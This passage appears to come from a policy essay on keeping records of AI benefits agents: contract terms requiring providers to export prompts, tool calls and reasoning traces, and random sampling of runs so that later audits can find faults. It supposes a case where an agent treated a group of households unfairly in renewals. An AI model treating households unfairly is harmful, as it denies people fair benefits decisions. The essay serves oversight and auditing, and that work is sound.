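Seattle's policy, which MRSC quotes, makes it a condition of purchase that every approved generative AI product or vendor support retrieval and export of all prompts and outputs. This is a good start, but the requirement doesn't mention tool calls or reasoning traces, and the city could still lose records if nobody exports them before the provider deletes them.

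A contract for a benefits agent should also require the provider to deliver every prompt, tool call, result and output as the run happens, in a format that other software can read, along with any reasoning text the provider releases. It should set a deadline, perhaps one working day, for the provider to stop deleting after a written request. The provider should also have to notify the office before changing or withdrawing a model, and confirm when it has deleted its copies. New Jersey advises agencies to ensure by contract that systems stay available for every retention period. But case files may have to be kept until 2043, so moving the records into the office's own storage is more realistic.

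A large state can probably get these terms more easily than a small county, which might have to buy through a state contract. An office that can't explain its suspensions without the raw reasoning trace should choose a different model or have a caseworker make the decision.

An office may delete the traces of its renewals when the retention period ends in year three, and someone may discover in year five that the agent had treated a group of households unfairly in those renewals. Keeping a random sample of complete runs for longer would help. For the agency with 10,000 runs a day, a 1% sample would contain 36,500 runs a year and take up about 29 GB. If one run in 500 had the fault, a year's sample would contain about 73 examples.

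A smaller office would need to sample a larger share of its transcripts. With 100,000 renewals a year, a 1% sample would contain about two faulty runs on average, and would have roughly a one in seven chance of containing none. A 10% sample would contain about 20. The office would keep the sampled households' data for longer, so it should restrict access to that data and set a final deletion date.

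The sample could show that the fault existed and roughly how common it was, but it probably wouldn't include the run for any particular household that complained in year five. That household would have to rely on the parts of the transcript in its case file, which is a good reason to keep the query, the answer and the instructions longest.
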